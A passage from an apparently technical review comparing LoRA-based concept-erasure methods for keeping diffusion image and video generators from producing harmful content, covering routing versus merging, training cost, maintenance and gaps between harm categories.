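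Choosing only one component can also fail. *FADE* (2026), which applies gated LoRAs to video generators, lets more than one LoRA act together because a prompt may mention several erased concepts, although one or two LoRAs are usually enough. *DyME* (2025) also combines LoRAs on demand, because the risk of interference in a fixed merged set grows with every concept it includes. For newer single-stream transformers, *Z-Erase* instead restricts each LoRA so that they stay largely independent and a developer can merge them without further training.

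### Cost, upkeep and gaps between categories

Training a separate expert for each kind of risk is practical. One AlignGuard expert takes about two hours to train on a single graphics card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL, so all seven take about 14 hours and 126 hours, respectively. The experts are merged into one LoRA, which does not slow generation. *SafeDiffusion-R1*, which trains one model without experts, takes about 72 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

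Upkeep is a bigger burden. To add an eighth category to AlignGuard, a developer would have to make new pairs, train another expert and merge again. The new expert could displace neurons that were protecting against something else, so the developer would also have to retest every category. Under the original procedure, a new base model needs new pairs too, because the model generates its own training images. *PromptGuard* is easier to extend, since a new soft prompt goes after the existing ones. Finer divisions increase the work. Kil and colleagues' method uses 28 groups for the seven I2P categories, each with its own examples.

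The choice also depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Liu and colleagues recommend folding the merged LoRA into the released model. A developer cannot do that with a component that changes with the prompt, so routing suits hosted services better.

Harm categories also leave gaps and overlap. Poppi and colleagues compared a common list of 20 categories with 578 harmful concepts and found eight clusters that the list covered poorly. They added these clusters, which include discrimination, extremist ideologies and body shaming, to the list as new categories. Many concepts belong to several categories. Rape, for example, falls under sexual content, violence and abuse. Poppi and colleagues train one text encoder on all 28 categories instead of building a separate component for each, so the protection works without first assigning a prompt to a category.

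Strict specialisation would make such gaps worse. *FADE* limits interference by training each LoRA to leave the model's output unchanged for prompts about the other erased concepts. But a harm that no LoRA covers would get little protection, whereas AlignGuard's experts also protect against harms well outside their own categories. When Liu and colleagues tested the merged LoRA on 200 harmful concepts missing from its training data, the harmful rate fell from 41% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 45% to 6% on SDXL. Some overlap between components is therefore an advantage for toxic content. That advantage probably wouldn't extend to a harm such as removing a woman's hijab from her photograph, because the finished picture resembles the pleasant scenes that the training rewards.
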